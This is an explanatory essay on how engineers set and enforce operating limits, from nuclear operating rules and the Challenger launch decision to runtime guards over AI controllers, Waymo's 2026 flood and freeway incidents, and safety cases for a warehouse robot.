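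Aircraft sometimes exceed their limit loads. In 1966 severe turbulence near Mount Fuji broke up a BOAC Boeing 707. Investigators put the gust load well above the design limit. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell 30,000 feet in under two and a half minutes after an engine lost power, and reached as much as 5 g before the captain recovered. It landed safely, although that was well above the ultimate load factor of 3.75 g. The aircraft had burned much of its fuel, so each g put less load on the wings than it would have just after take-off.

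### Operating rules at nuclear plants

In Britain, nuclear operating limits come from the safety analysis. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* tells inspectors to look for a "golden thread" linking each rule to the safety case. Some rules set a maximum temperature or pressure. Others set how many pumps must work, the minimum crew size, or the reading at which an automatic system must act.

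The 6-metre rule at the flooded plant could have come from a calculation like this one. The analysis of the 7-metre flood assumed that the plant had been off for a day. Suppose it also assumed that the river rises by at most 3 centimetres an hour. The river could then rise 72 centimetres in a day, so the operators must shut the plant down before the water reaches 6.28 metres. The gauge may read 10 centimetres too low. The operators check it every four hours, and the river could rise another 12 centimetres between checks. Subtracting both margins from 6.28 metres gives 6.06, which the engineers round down to 6.

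ONR asks for allowances of this kind so that an instrument error or a delay can't hide a breach. But the rule also depends on the assumed rate of rise. If new embankments upstream let the river rise at 6 centimetres an hour, the same calculation gives a limit of 5.22 metres. Operators who still shut down at 6 metres would be following their rule, but the analysis behind it would no longer apply.

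ONR illustrates the spacing of limits with a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose analysts can show that four canisters are safe together but can't show that five are. Four is then the safety limit. If the work needs only one canister at a time, the operating rule should allow only one, and safety measures should prevent more than two from being present. A worker who brings in a second canister by mistake breaks the operating rule, but the glovebox still holds two fewer canisters than the safety limit.

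Rules also have to be usable. A reactor analysis might limit the heat passing through the surface of the fuel, but operators can't measure that directly, so ONR prefers limits on the pressures and temperatures they can measure. ONR also tells inspectors to challenge rules that serve commercial targets. Operators must still look for practicable improvements, because obeying every rule doesn't prove that the risk is as low as it reasonably could be.

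Some plants can leave the normal envelope for a fixed time. ONR gives the example of a plant that normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps. Its rules might allow three for 24 hours during maintenance, perhaps at reduced power, and two for a shorter period before the operators must begin to shut down. Shutting a reactor down immediately has risks, because it disturbs the plant and gives the operators more to do, so a short, controlled excursion can be safer if it ends on time.

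### Staying safe from every permitted state

A list of permitted conditions can allow a situation from which there is no safe way out. For example, an automated car could be travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a dry road, 10 metres behind a parked lorry. Its speed and the weather would both be within its limits, but it would need 50 metres to stop.

Control engineers therefore look for a viability domain, a set of states in which the system always has some action that keeps it inside the set. The moving car behind the lorry is outside any such domain because every available action leads to a crash. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term for regions of operation in which a system remains safe. They point out that engineers can often tell from a few external measurements whether a system is in such a region, much as a vet monitors an animal's temperature, breathing and heart rate. A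 reactor's protection system monitors pressure, temperature, flow and nuclear activity without a detailed model of the core. A simple device called a guard can then enforce the limits even if nobody fully understands the component it monitors.

For the car, the limit follows from its stopping distance. Suppose its sensors can see *D* metres ahead, it takes *t* seconds to react, and its brakes slow it by *a* metres per second every second. At speed *v* it travels *vt* metres before it begins to brake and *v*²/2*a* metres while braking. It can stop for a stationary obstacle that comes into view if

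*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *D*

Solving for the highest permitted speed gives

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*aD*) − *at*

With 50 metres of visibility, a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 m/s², a car's speed limit is 20 m/s, because it covers 10 metres during the reaction time and 40 while braking. A wet road might reduce the braking to 3 m/s², and fog might halve the visibility.

| Road | 50 m visibility | 25 m visibility |
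|---|---|---|
| Dry (5 m/s²) | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 13.5 m/s (49 km/h) |
| Wet (3 m/s²) | 15.9 m/s (57 km/h) | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |

Limits therefore interact. Suppose the developer's list allows speeds up to 20 m/s, wet roads, and visibility down to 25 metres, as three separate entries. A car could then drive at 20 m/s on a wet road in fog. It would need 77 metres to stop, and would still be travelling at 17.6 m/s (63 km/h) when it hit an obstacle that appeared 25 metres ahead. The developer could apply the lowest speed in all conditions, but then the car would be limited to 39 km/h on a clear, dry day. It is better to make the speed limit depend on the other two conditions.

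Even the formula assumes that conditions stay the same. A car that enters a fog bank at 20 m/s on a dry road takes half a second to react and 1.3 seconds to brake to 13.5 m/s, and travels about 32 metres in that time. To stay inside the viability domain, it has to start slowing before it reaches the fog. The obstacle may also be moving. If it is an oncoming car that brakes in the same way, each car has only half the visible distance to stop in, so the limit on a clear, dry road falls from 20 m/s to 13.5 m/s.

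### Writing the envelope down for automated vehicles

SAE International's engineering standard *J3016* (2021) defines an automated vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which its driving automation system is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on weather, place and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. In one example, a vehicle may drive only inside a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

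SAE International doesn't treat every brief change in conditions as a departure from the domain. For example, a motorway system that needs clearly visible lane lines may continue through a short stretch of faded ones by following a map or the vehicle in front. If the lines stay faint for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat to take over. The limit therefore includes how long the lines can stay faint, just as the nuclear plant's limit includes how long a pump can be under repair.

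The international standard ISO 34503, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), supplies a list of attributes for describing a domain, under three headings.

| Heading | Examples of attributes |
|---|---|
| Scenery | Road type, lanes, junctions, signs, road surface |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, light, data connection |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users, and the automated vehicle itself |

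Developers can include a condition, exclude it, or make it depend on another, so they can write the stopping-distance rule into the domain. ISO also asks for objective boundaries. A sensor can check whether there is "less than 5 millimetres of rain an hour", but engineers and passengers may disagree about what counts as "light rain".

The ISO standard distinguishes the conditions a vehicle can handle from the target operational domain, meaning the conditions in the place where it will drive. A city may have hailstorms, parades and flooded underpasses that the vehicle's developer never considered. ISO accepts that in practice no written domain for a vehicle will cover everything in such a place. It therefore expects developers to give the vehicle a way to reach a safe state when it meets something outside its written domain, and to test it both inside and outside that domain.

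Developers cannot test every combination of conditions inside the domain. Twenty attributes with four values each give 4^20 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) proposes writing domains in a form that computers can read, so that developers can link each test to the conditions it covers and find conditions that no test covers. This works best when people can name the conditions that matter, which is easier for roads than for requests sent to a language model.

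### Learning the domain from data

Experts can usually give a sensible range for speed or altitude, but they find it harder to describe how dozens of conditions limit one another. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the operating domain from records of operation.

Their method treats every recorded state as a point in a space with one dimension per condition. It surrounds each point with a smooth hill whose height is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. If α₁, α₂ and so on are the heights of the different hills at a new state, the state's overall score is

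α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…

For example, a state where two hills have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 scores 0.8. A state counts as inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. The engineers choose the threshold using valid records they set aside, so that it wrongly excludes only a chosen share of similar states, such as 10%. If they also have examples of forbidden states, the program narrows the nearby hills until each example gets a very low score.

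Christensen and colleagues tested the method on research versions of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system, whose correct domain they already knew. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that tells pilots to climb or descend and 385,925 for the part that tells them to turn, then tested the method on a million new states for each. More than 99% of the states it accepted were inside the domain, but it recognised only 59% of the valid states for the climb-or-descend part and 46% for the turning part. It missed so many because the recorded flights had never visited large areas of the permitted domain.

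In a separate test, the researchers cut a region out of the permitted domain. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 55% of the test states in the forbidden region. The new method accepted 4.2%, but only 0.55% after they gave it examples from the region.

These errors are mostly on the cautious side, although a system that rejects half of its valid conditions would raise many false alarms. A more serious limitation, which Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the method finds where a system has operated rather than where it is safe to operate. If operators have often run a machine dangerously without consequences, the learned domain will include those dangerous conditions.

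### Giving the domain a probability distribution

A developer can test every kind of condition in a domain and still misjudge how often the system will fail. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) explains that Europe's aviation regulator expects data to be complete, meaning it covers the combinations of conditions in the domain, and representative, meaning it contains them in the right proportions. Most existing work deals only with completeness.

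Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, uses a program that tells cats from dogs to show why the proportions in a test set matter. The program recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so a customer there would get 90.7%. Both testers calculated correctly, but their figures don't apply in Germany because their test sets had different proportions of cats and dogs.

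Wiesbrock attaches probabilities to the written domain. Experts list what can occur and how common each item is. They describe the dependencies in simple terms, such as "the faster the line, the gentler its curves", and a program calculates the probability of each combination. Testers can draw random cases from the result or use it to reweight tests they have already run.

Wiesbrock demonstrated this on a simplified railway, with weather, signals, stations, woods, and cars on two roads that cross the track. The program generated plausible scenes, including long, gentle curves for high-speed lines and tighter ones for urban lines. The demonstration shows that engineers can build such a model, but it has not yet had a full trial on a working AI system.

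Testers can also use the model to calculate how many cases they need. Measuring a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000 to within half its value, with 95% confidence, takes around 15,400 random tests by Wiesbrock's formula. A rate of 1 in a million takes about 15.4 million, so testers would have to run most of them in simulation.

An average over the whole domain can hide a dangerous part of it. Wiesbrock imagines a train that must fail to detect no more than 1 in 100 million people on the track. It fails to detect 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 1 in 50 million with dark skin. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly 1 in 100 million, although the failure rate for people with dark skin is twice the permitted rate. Wiesbrock would therefore apply the requirement to each group separately. Rare conditions, such as fog on a wet road, also carry little weight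 in random testing, so developers need to test severe conditions deliberately.

### How the limits eroded before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings were supposed to seal each joint, but cold rubber is slower to spring back and close a gap. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), 15 Fahrenheit degrees colder than at any previous launch.

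The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which they had flown. NASA managers objected that the company was inventing a new launch rule at the last minute. The rule for the shuttle as a whole allowed launches down to 31°F, so the launch was formally inside the envelope, but nobody had shown that the seals worked at that temperature. After a private discussion, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The presidential commission on the accident heard that the engineers had felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally they had to prove it was safe.

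The evidence was stronger than the engineers showed. They had concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which included one at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission also counted the undamaged flights and found that seals had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300, though this somewhat overstates the evidence because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the data. In 1989 the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated from the flight record that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic seal failure.

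NASA had been loosening its limits on damage to the shuttle's O-rings for years. The original design didn't allow hot gas to damage the rings at all. When engineers found a burned ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they tested how much damage a ring could take and decided there was enough margin, and NASA kept flying. In 1985, after gas burned through one ring and damaged its backup, NASA imposed a formal constraint on launches. The manager responsible then waived it for each later flight.

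The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized the reasoning behind these decisions. Officials had noted that gas had burned a ring to only a third of the depth at which it would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under a permitted load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam wasn't supposed to crack. The airliner rule applies the same principle by forbidding permanent damage at the limit load.

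A domain learned from the shuttle's flight records would probably have flagged the last launch as unfamiliar. It would also have accepted the earlier flights that damaged the seals, because the shuttle returned each time.

After studying the decision for nearly a decade, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had largely followed the rules. Vaughan had expected to find them breaking rules to keep to a schedule. Each time the seals behaved unexpectedly, engineers investigated, found a reason to accept the damage, and recorded it through the official process. The accepted damage then became the baseline for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Careful people can move a limit a long way in this way without deciding to, because nobody compares the latest step with the original design.

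Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan's account put too much weight on culture and too little on power. Some of the engineers did not see the damage as normal. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned in a memo in July 1985 that a seal failure could cost lives, and Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the final recommendation. Vaughan's account better explains the years before 1986, when Thiokol's engineers themselves accepted the damage at reviews. Perrow's objection is more persuasive about the night before the launch, when the engineers asked for a limit and people with more authority refused it.

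The pattern returned in 2003, when foam from the fuel tank struck Columbia's wing during launch and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. Under the design rules, nothing was supposed to hit the shuttle. But foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which investigators had pictures, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

British nuclear plants have two defences against this kind of drift. Operators must periodically repeat their safety analysis, partly because, as ONR notes, people may modify a plant gradually or use it in ways its designers did not foresee. Inspectors also look for long-standing "temporary" operating rules and ask why nobody has withdrawn them or justified making them permanent.

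## Detecting the edge of the envelope and stopping safely

The operators behind the flood wall can obey the 6-metre rule because they have a gauge, someone to read it and a shutdown procedure that works. An automated system needs an equivalent of each. These are hardest to provide when the main component is a neural network, because nobody can check what it will do in every possible state. Engineers can then add a separate monitor that measures a few quantities and overrides the network when one reaches its limit.

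### A simple guard over a complex controller

Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system as long as it works properly. A simpler backup controller performs less well, but engineers have verified it thoroughly. A small decision module switches between the two.

Sha illustrated the idea with sorting. Suppose programmers have two sorting programs, a fast one they can't prove correct and a slow one they can. They run the fast program first and allow it only to swap items, so that it can't lose any. If it takes too long or leaves the list out of order, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct and usually quick, and the check is much simpler than the fast program.

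A list can wait while a second program sorts it, but a moving car has to be under control throughout. For a physical machine, the engineers therefore proceed like this:

1. They choose the backup action, such as full braking.
2. They calculate its recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can always keep the machine safe.
3. Many times a second, the guard measures the current state and works out the worst the complex controller could do before the next check.
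4. If that would take the machine outside the recovery region, the guard hands control to the backup.

The car in the earlier example needed 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second on a dry road. If its guard checks ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks, so a guard set to take over at 50 metres could act too late. If the AI might also be accelerating at 3 m/s², the guard has to act about 53.4 metres from the obstacle.

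Sha gave the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated, and its secondary controller uses the older control laws of the Boeing 747. Aviation engineers call the general approach run-time assurance. ASTM International, a standards body, published a standard practice for its use in drones in 2017 and extended it to other aircraft in 2021.

### Slowing down before the limit

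A control barrier function changes the complex controller's command by the smallest amount that keeps the system safe, whereas Simplex switches to a different controller. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes control barrier functions for self-driving laboratories, in which an AI model plans experiments and robots carry them out.

Engineers define a quantity *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, so it measures the remaining margin. The guard permits only commands that satisfy

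d*h*/d*t* ≥ −γ*h*

where γ is a positive constant that the engineers choose. In words, the margin may shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left, and at the limit it may not shrink at all.

Suppose a vessel must stay below 100°C, with *h* = 100 minus its temperature and γ = 0.1 per minute. The AI may heat it by up to 4 degrees a minute at 60°C, by only 1 degree a minute at 90°C, and not at all at 100°C. If the AI asks for 3 degrees a minute, the guard allows it at 60°C but cuts the rate to 1 at 90°C.

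This guarantee depends on a permitted command always being available. Suppose the chemicals release enough heat to warm the vessel by 2 degrees a minute even with full cooling. Above 80°C no command meets the condition, and the vessel will pass 100°C whatever the guard does. The engineers have to set a lower limit, from which cooling can still keep the vessel below 100°C, or use less of the chemicals. The limit must lie inside a viability domain, a set of states from which some command can always keep the vessel within that set.

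The mathematics also assumes that the guard measures and corrects the vessel's temperature continuously. If it checks only every 12 minutes, a vessel at 90°C that warms by the permitted 1 degree a minute will reach 102°C before the next check. If the thermometer reads 3 degrees low, the guard may let the vessel settle at 103°C.

Laboratory robots receive separate instructions that take time to finish, so *Safe-SDL* adds a procedure borrowed from databases. The software reserves the equipment, simulates the instruction, tests the result against the limits, carries out the instruction and confirms the outcome. If any stage fails, the software cancels the operation and tries to restore the earlier state. The tests before execution matter most because a robot can't undo some steps, such as mixing two chemicals.

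When a system has several limits, a command must satisfy the condition for all of them at once, and sometimes no command can. For example, a car may be able to avoid debris only by crossing into a closed lane, so its designers must decide in advance which limit it may break.

### Pulling up before the ground

In 2014 the US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which monitors human pilots and has the best record of any such guard. By the Air Force's count, pilots flying working aircraft into the ground had caused about a quarter of F-16 losses and three-quarters of F-16 pilot deaths. Some of these pilots had lost consciousness in a hard turn, and others had lost track of where the ground was.

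The F-16's ground collision avoidance system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares it with a stored terrain map. When the predicted path comes within a small buffer of the ground, the system performs the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot. Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In a cockpit recording published in 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive while the instructor radioed the student to recover.

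Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. A system that kept taking control in low-level flight would be dangerous, and pilots would switch it off. Waiting until the last moment to intervene solves most of this problem, because a pilot who is awake and aware of the ground will already have pulled up.

The system works so well partly because its task is narrow. A few numbers describe the danger, the terrain doesn't move, and the same manoeuvre is nearly always the right response. Preventing collisions with other aircraft requires a separate system.

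### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Researchers have tried to detect when a camera image is unlike anything in a neural network's training data, which an altimeter can't show. This work is called out-of-distribution detection.

A network that classifies images gives each possible label a probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) proposed a simple baseline detector that raises an alarm if the highest probability is low. However, networks are often confident about images they have never learned to classify. Lee and colleagues (2018) instead compared the network's internal activity on a new image with its activity on training images, using the Mahalanobis distance, which analysts also use to judge whether a bank's stress scenario is plausible.

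Another idea is to train a model to estimate how probable each image is, then reject improbable ones. In 2019, Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which it had never seen, than to the kind of photographs it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues compared dozens of detectors in *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), using networks trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object. They measured how often a detector gives a random unfamiliar image a higher alarm score than a random familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. The leading methods that need no retraining scored about 96% on images very different from the training data, but only about 78% on unfamiliar images that resembled it.

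Detectors with those scores can still reject many familiar images. If the alarm scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector that scores 96% and is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar images will also reject about a fifth of familiar ones. A detector that scores 78% will reject about 71% of familiar images at the same catch rate.

Better detectors will reduce these errors but won't eliminate them. Fang and colleagues proved in 2022 that no method can be guaranteed to learn the distinction when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A detector could flag a harmless new advertisement on a bus but not a familiar row of traffic cones, even though the cones may mean that people are working on the road behind them.

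### Why most stops are false

Even a good detector will usually be wrong when it stops the system, because real departures from the envelope are rare. Suppose a system leaves its envelope 10 times in 10,000 hours of operation. If the detector catches 95% of departures and raises one false alarm every 100 hours, it will make an average of 9.5 justified stops and 100 needless ones, so about 91% of its stops will be needless.

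If *N* is the number of real departures, *d* the share the detector catches and *F* the number of false alarms, the share of stops that are false is

*F* / (*F* + *dN*)

Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% hardly changes this figure. Cutting false alarms to one every 1,000 hours lowers it to 51%. Yet even one false alarm in 100 hours is a demanding target for a detector that checks images, because a camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 3.6 million in that time. Designers can make the system wait for several suspicious images in a row, but then it reacts later.

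A high share of false stops is acceptable if stopping is safe. Suppose a car leaves its operating envelope 10 times, and the detector catches 95% of these departures but also triggers 100 false stops, for an average of 109.5 stops in all. If each undetected departure has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a serious crash, the departures would cause one crash on average without the detector and 0.05 with it. If one stop in 100,000 causes a crash, the stops add only about 0.001 crashes, and the detector is clearly worth having. On a fast road with no shoulder, however, one stop in 100 might cause a crash. The stops would then add about 1.1 crashes, making the car more dangerous with the detector than without it.

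### A place to stop

SAE International's standard defines an automated vehicle's safe state, called the minimal risk condition, as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the vehicle can't or shouldn't complete its trip. A vehicle with no driver must reach this condition without human help, for example by stopping in its lane, pulling off the road or driving back to its depot.

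Which of these is safest depends on the situation. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and then stopped. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so the robotaxi pulled over to clear the road, as designed, and dragged her about 20 feet. Standing still would have been much safer. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

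Other machines have no state in which they can be left alone. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its safe state needs working pumps or some other cooling, which Fukushima Daiichi lost. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

Many robotaxis can also request advice from a person at a control centre, but this works only if they don't all do so at once. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo reported in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the spike in requests caused a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

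Suppose a control centre can answer 20 requests a minute from driverless cars and normally receives 5. If a power cut raises this to 30, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car will wait half an hour. This is a common-cause failure, because the same event that makes the cars need help also uses up the centre's capacity to give it. Waymo addressed this problem by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could decide for themselves more often.

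### Waymo's floods in 2026

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo reported the incident to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, which published the filing as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

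Detection had therefore worked, but the limit was poorly set. On faster roads, the software could respond to deep water by slowing down when it should have stopped. The same day, Waymo narrowed the envelope for all 3,791 of its driverless cars, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads that were likely to flood. NHTSA told the company it still had to supply a final remedy. In May, after an incident with another empty car, Waymo paused its Atlanta service while it worked on flood detection, according to Quartz (2026).

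A storm on 18 November tested the narrower envelope. Waymo said it had tracked the storm for hours and cut its fleet in advance, according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets*. At about 10:20 a.m., a robotaxi stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that the car blocked one of the few lanes other drivers could still use. A passenger elsewhere had spent an hour and a half in a car that pulled over about ten times, and could no longer reach customer support. Another car was disabled about three miles away, at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Waymo paused the whole service shortly after 11.

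The car on Oak Street detected the water and stopped, as the car in April should have done. But it failed to reach a safe state, because stopping there protected the car while creating a hazard for everyone behind it. Waymo's limit for withdrawing the fleet also came too late. Hundreds of cars can't leave the road at once, so the decision to withdraw them has to come while the streets are still passable. The operators behind the flood wall shut down at 6 metres for the same reason.

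Five days later, Waymo changed its limit, pausing the service at 4 a.m. on 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and very high tides (Leib, 2026, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*). A rule based on forecasts will sometimes stop the service for a storm that never arrives, but if the storm does come, the cars are already in their depots, where they can't block a street.

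### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars also kept entering closed lanes. In six incidents in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, they drove past closure signs on ramps and into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. In June the company recalled 3,871 cars. In its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), it attributed the problem to software that had failed to recognise construction zones, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

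In Phoenix the cars did not detect the road closures that limited where they could drive. Road agencies had planned the closures in advance, so Waymo could also have kept the cars out by marking the closures on its maps. The other cause was that two limits conflicted, as when a car can avoid debris only by entering a closed lane, and the software relaxed the wrong one.

Waymo's update improved the recognition of construction zones and gave them higher priority. In case the update fails, a car that detects that it may be in a construction zone now slows down, and remote staff can give it more help. Waymo resumed freeway driving on 25 June.

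The problem returned in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Three cars entered a construction zone on Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo counted 13 entries in 38 days in the spring and 11 in 40 days in the autumn, so the update wasn't enough to prevent them. Its fleet had grown by about a sixth, and without the number of freeway miles in each period, these counts can't show whether the update helped.

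In another incident, a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder of Interstate 280 as it tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. InsideEVs' *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* explains that in this kind of "traffic break", police cars weave slowly across all the lanes to stop anyone passing. Human drivers who have never seen one usually stay behind the flashing lights. Only the behaviour of the police showed where the limit was, as there were no signs or cones.

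California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated entries into construction zones despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars, keeping them off freeways as an interim remedy. It issued a second recall the same day because the cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals, a fault it had already corrected with new software.

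Nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents, and Rivers notes Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The claim and the regulator's concern could both be justified, because an average over millions of ordinary miles includes very few miles near road crews, who rely on drivers staying out of closed lanes.

### Certifying the guard instead of the AI

If engineers can rely on an external guard, they may not need to prove that the AI is safe. *Safe-SDL* argues that such guards are essential because AI models do so badly on laboratory safety tests.

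A guard could greatly reduce the evidence needed. Suppose an AI component gives a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours, and its guard fails to block one such command in 100,000. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through once in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing that rate directly would take about 300 million hours of operation without a failure. Supporting the two rates separately takes about 3,000 hours of running the AI and 300,000 tests of the guard. Because the guard is simple, engineers can run those tests on a computer or replace some of them with a proof. They can also update the AI without repeating all the work on the guard, provided the new version doesn't change the assumptions behind that work.

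The main objection is that a guard responds only to what it measures. If 1% of the AI's dangerous commands come in situations that the guard's sensors can't distinguish from safe ones, one gets through every 100,000 hours instead of every 100 million. More testing in situations the guard can measure won't reveal this problem.

A guard that measured only the distance to the nearest object would not have stopped a Waymo car from driving between two cones into a closed lane, because the car could pass through the gap without touching anything. The danger was that the lane was reserved for a road crew, which a distance sensor can't detect. Engineers could add a measurement, for instance by having crews carry beacons that broadcast the closure, but the beacons would protect only crews that switched them on.

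A guard that acts on a false measurement can itself cause an accident. The Boeing 737 MAX had software meant to stop pilots from raising the nose too far, but one faulty sensor could trigger it wrongly. The designers of the F-16's system had good reason to make doing no harm their first priority. Engineers who certify a guard must therefore examine what it does when it is wrong, and whether its sensors can fail for the same reason as the AI's, for example because both rely on a lens that gets dirty in heavy rain.

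## Safety cases: joining the worst case and the envelope in one argument

Engineers who certify a guard still have to show that it suits the machine, the place and the people nearby. They do this in a safety case, which brings together the failures a system must survive, the limits it must keep to and the evidence for both. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a standard definition, under which the authors of a safety case must set out their reasoning and evidence for calling the system "safe for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and regulations made in 1992 required them for offshore oil and gas installations.

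A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before it hits anyone". Evidence is a test result, calculation or record that people can inspect. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. The context describes the system, where it will run and who will use it.

### A warehouse robot

Suppose a company wants a wheeled robot to carry shelves around a warehouse where people also work. (All figures are illustrative.) AI software steers the robot. A separate guard uses a laser scanner that detects a person 3 metres away, and applies two brakes. The engineers' safety case might look like this:

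| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The robot is acceptably safe to use in this warehouse |
| Context | Dry, level floor; loads up to 300 kg; speeds up to 1.5 m/s; trained adult staff |
| Sub-claim 1 | The engineers have found every important hazard |
| Sub-claim 2 | The robot stops before it hits a person, even with one brake broken |
| Sub-claim 3 | The load stays on, and a battery fire doesn't spread |
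| Sub-claim 4 | The robot stays within the context, or stops |
| Argument | If all four sub-claims are true in this context, so is the top claim |
| Evidence | Records of the hazard study; 300 braking tests with one brake disconnected; load and fire tests; tests of the speed limiter and of a sensor that detects water on the floor |

The engineers include the worst plausible failures in the safety case as hazards they must address. For collisions, they assume that the AI drives a fully loaded robot at top speed towards someone while one brake is broken. This bounding case also covers lighter loads, lower speeds and two working brakes. The guard takes 0.2 seconds to react, and one brake slows the robot at 1 m/s². By the stopping-distance formula used for the car, the robot stops in 1.43 metres, well within the scanner's range. The engineers must also give a reason for excluding the failure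 of both brakes at once, such as the use of different types of brake that close by themselves when the power fails.

A safety case includes the operating envelope as context, which is a condition on the top claim. All 300 braking tests took place on a dry floor. By the rule of three, 300 successes give 95% confidence that the robot will fail to stop in time on fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, but only on floors like that one.

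Suppose the company starts storing frozen food, and meltwater keeps triggering the floor sensor and stopping the robots. The managers ask to extend the envelope to wet floors. A single brake slows the robot at only 0.4 m/s² on a wet floor, so the robot needs 3.11 metres to stop, which makes sub-claim 2 false. The braking tests were accurate, but they no longer support the top claim. A speed limit of 1 m/s on wet floors would cut the stopping distance to 1.45 metres.

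The worst plausible failure can change as well. After a near miss, the engineers realise they had assumed people stand still. A worker looking at a phone may walk towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. The robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop from top speed on a dry floor. In that time the two together cover 4.15 metres, so they collide. Lowering the speed limit to 1 m/s everywhere reduces the combined distance to 2.62 metres.

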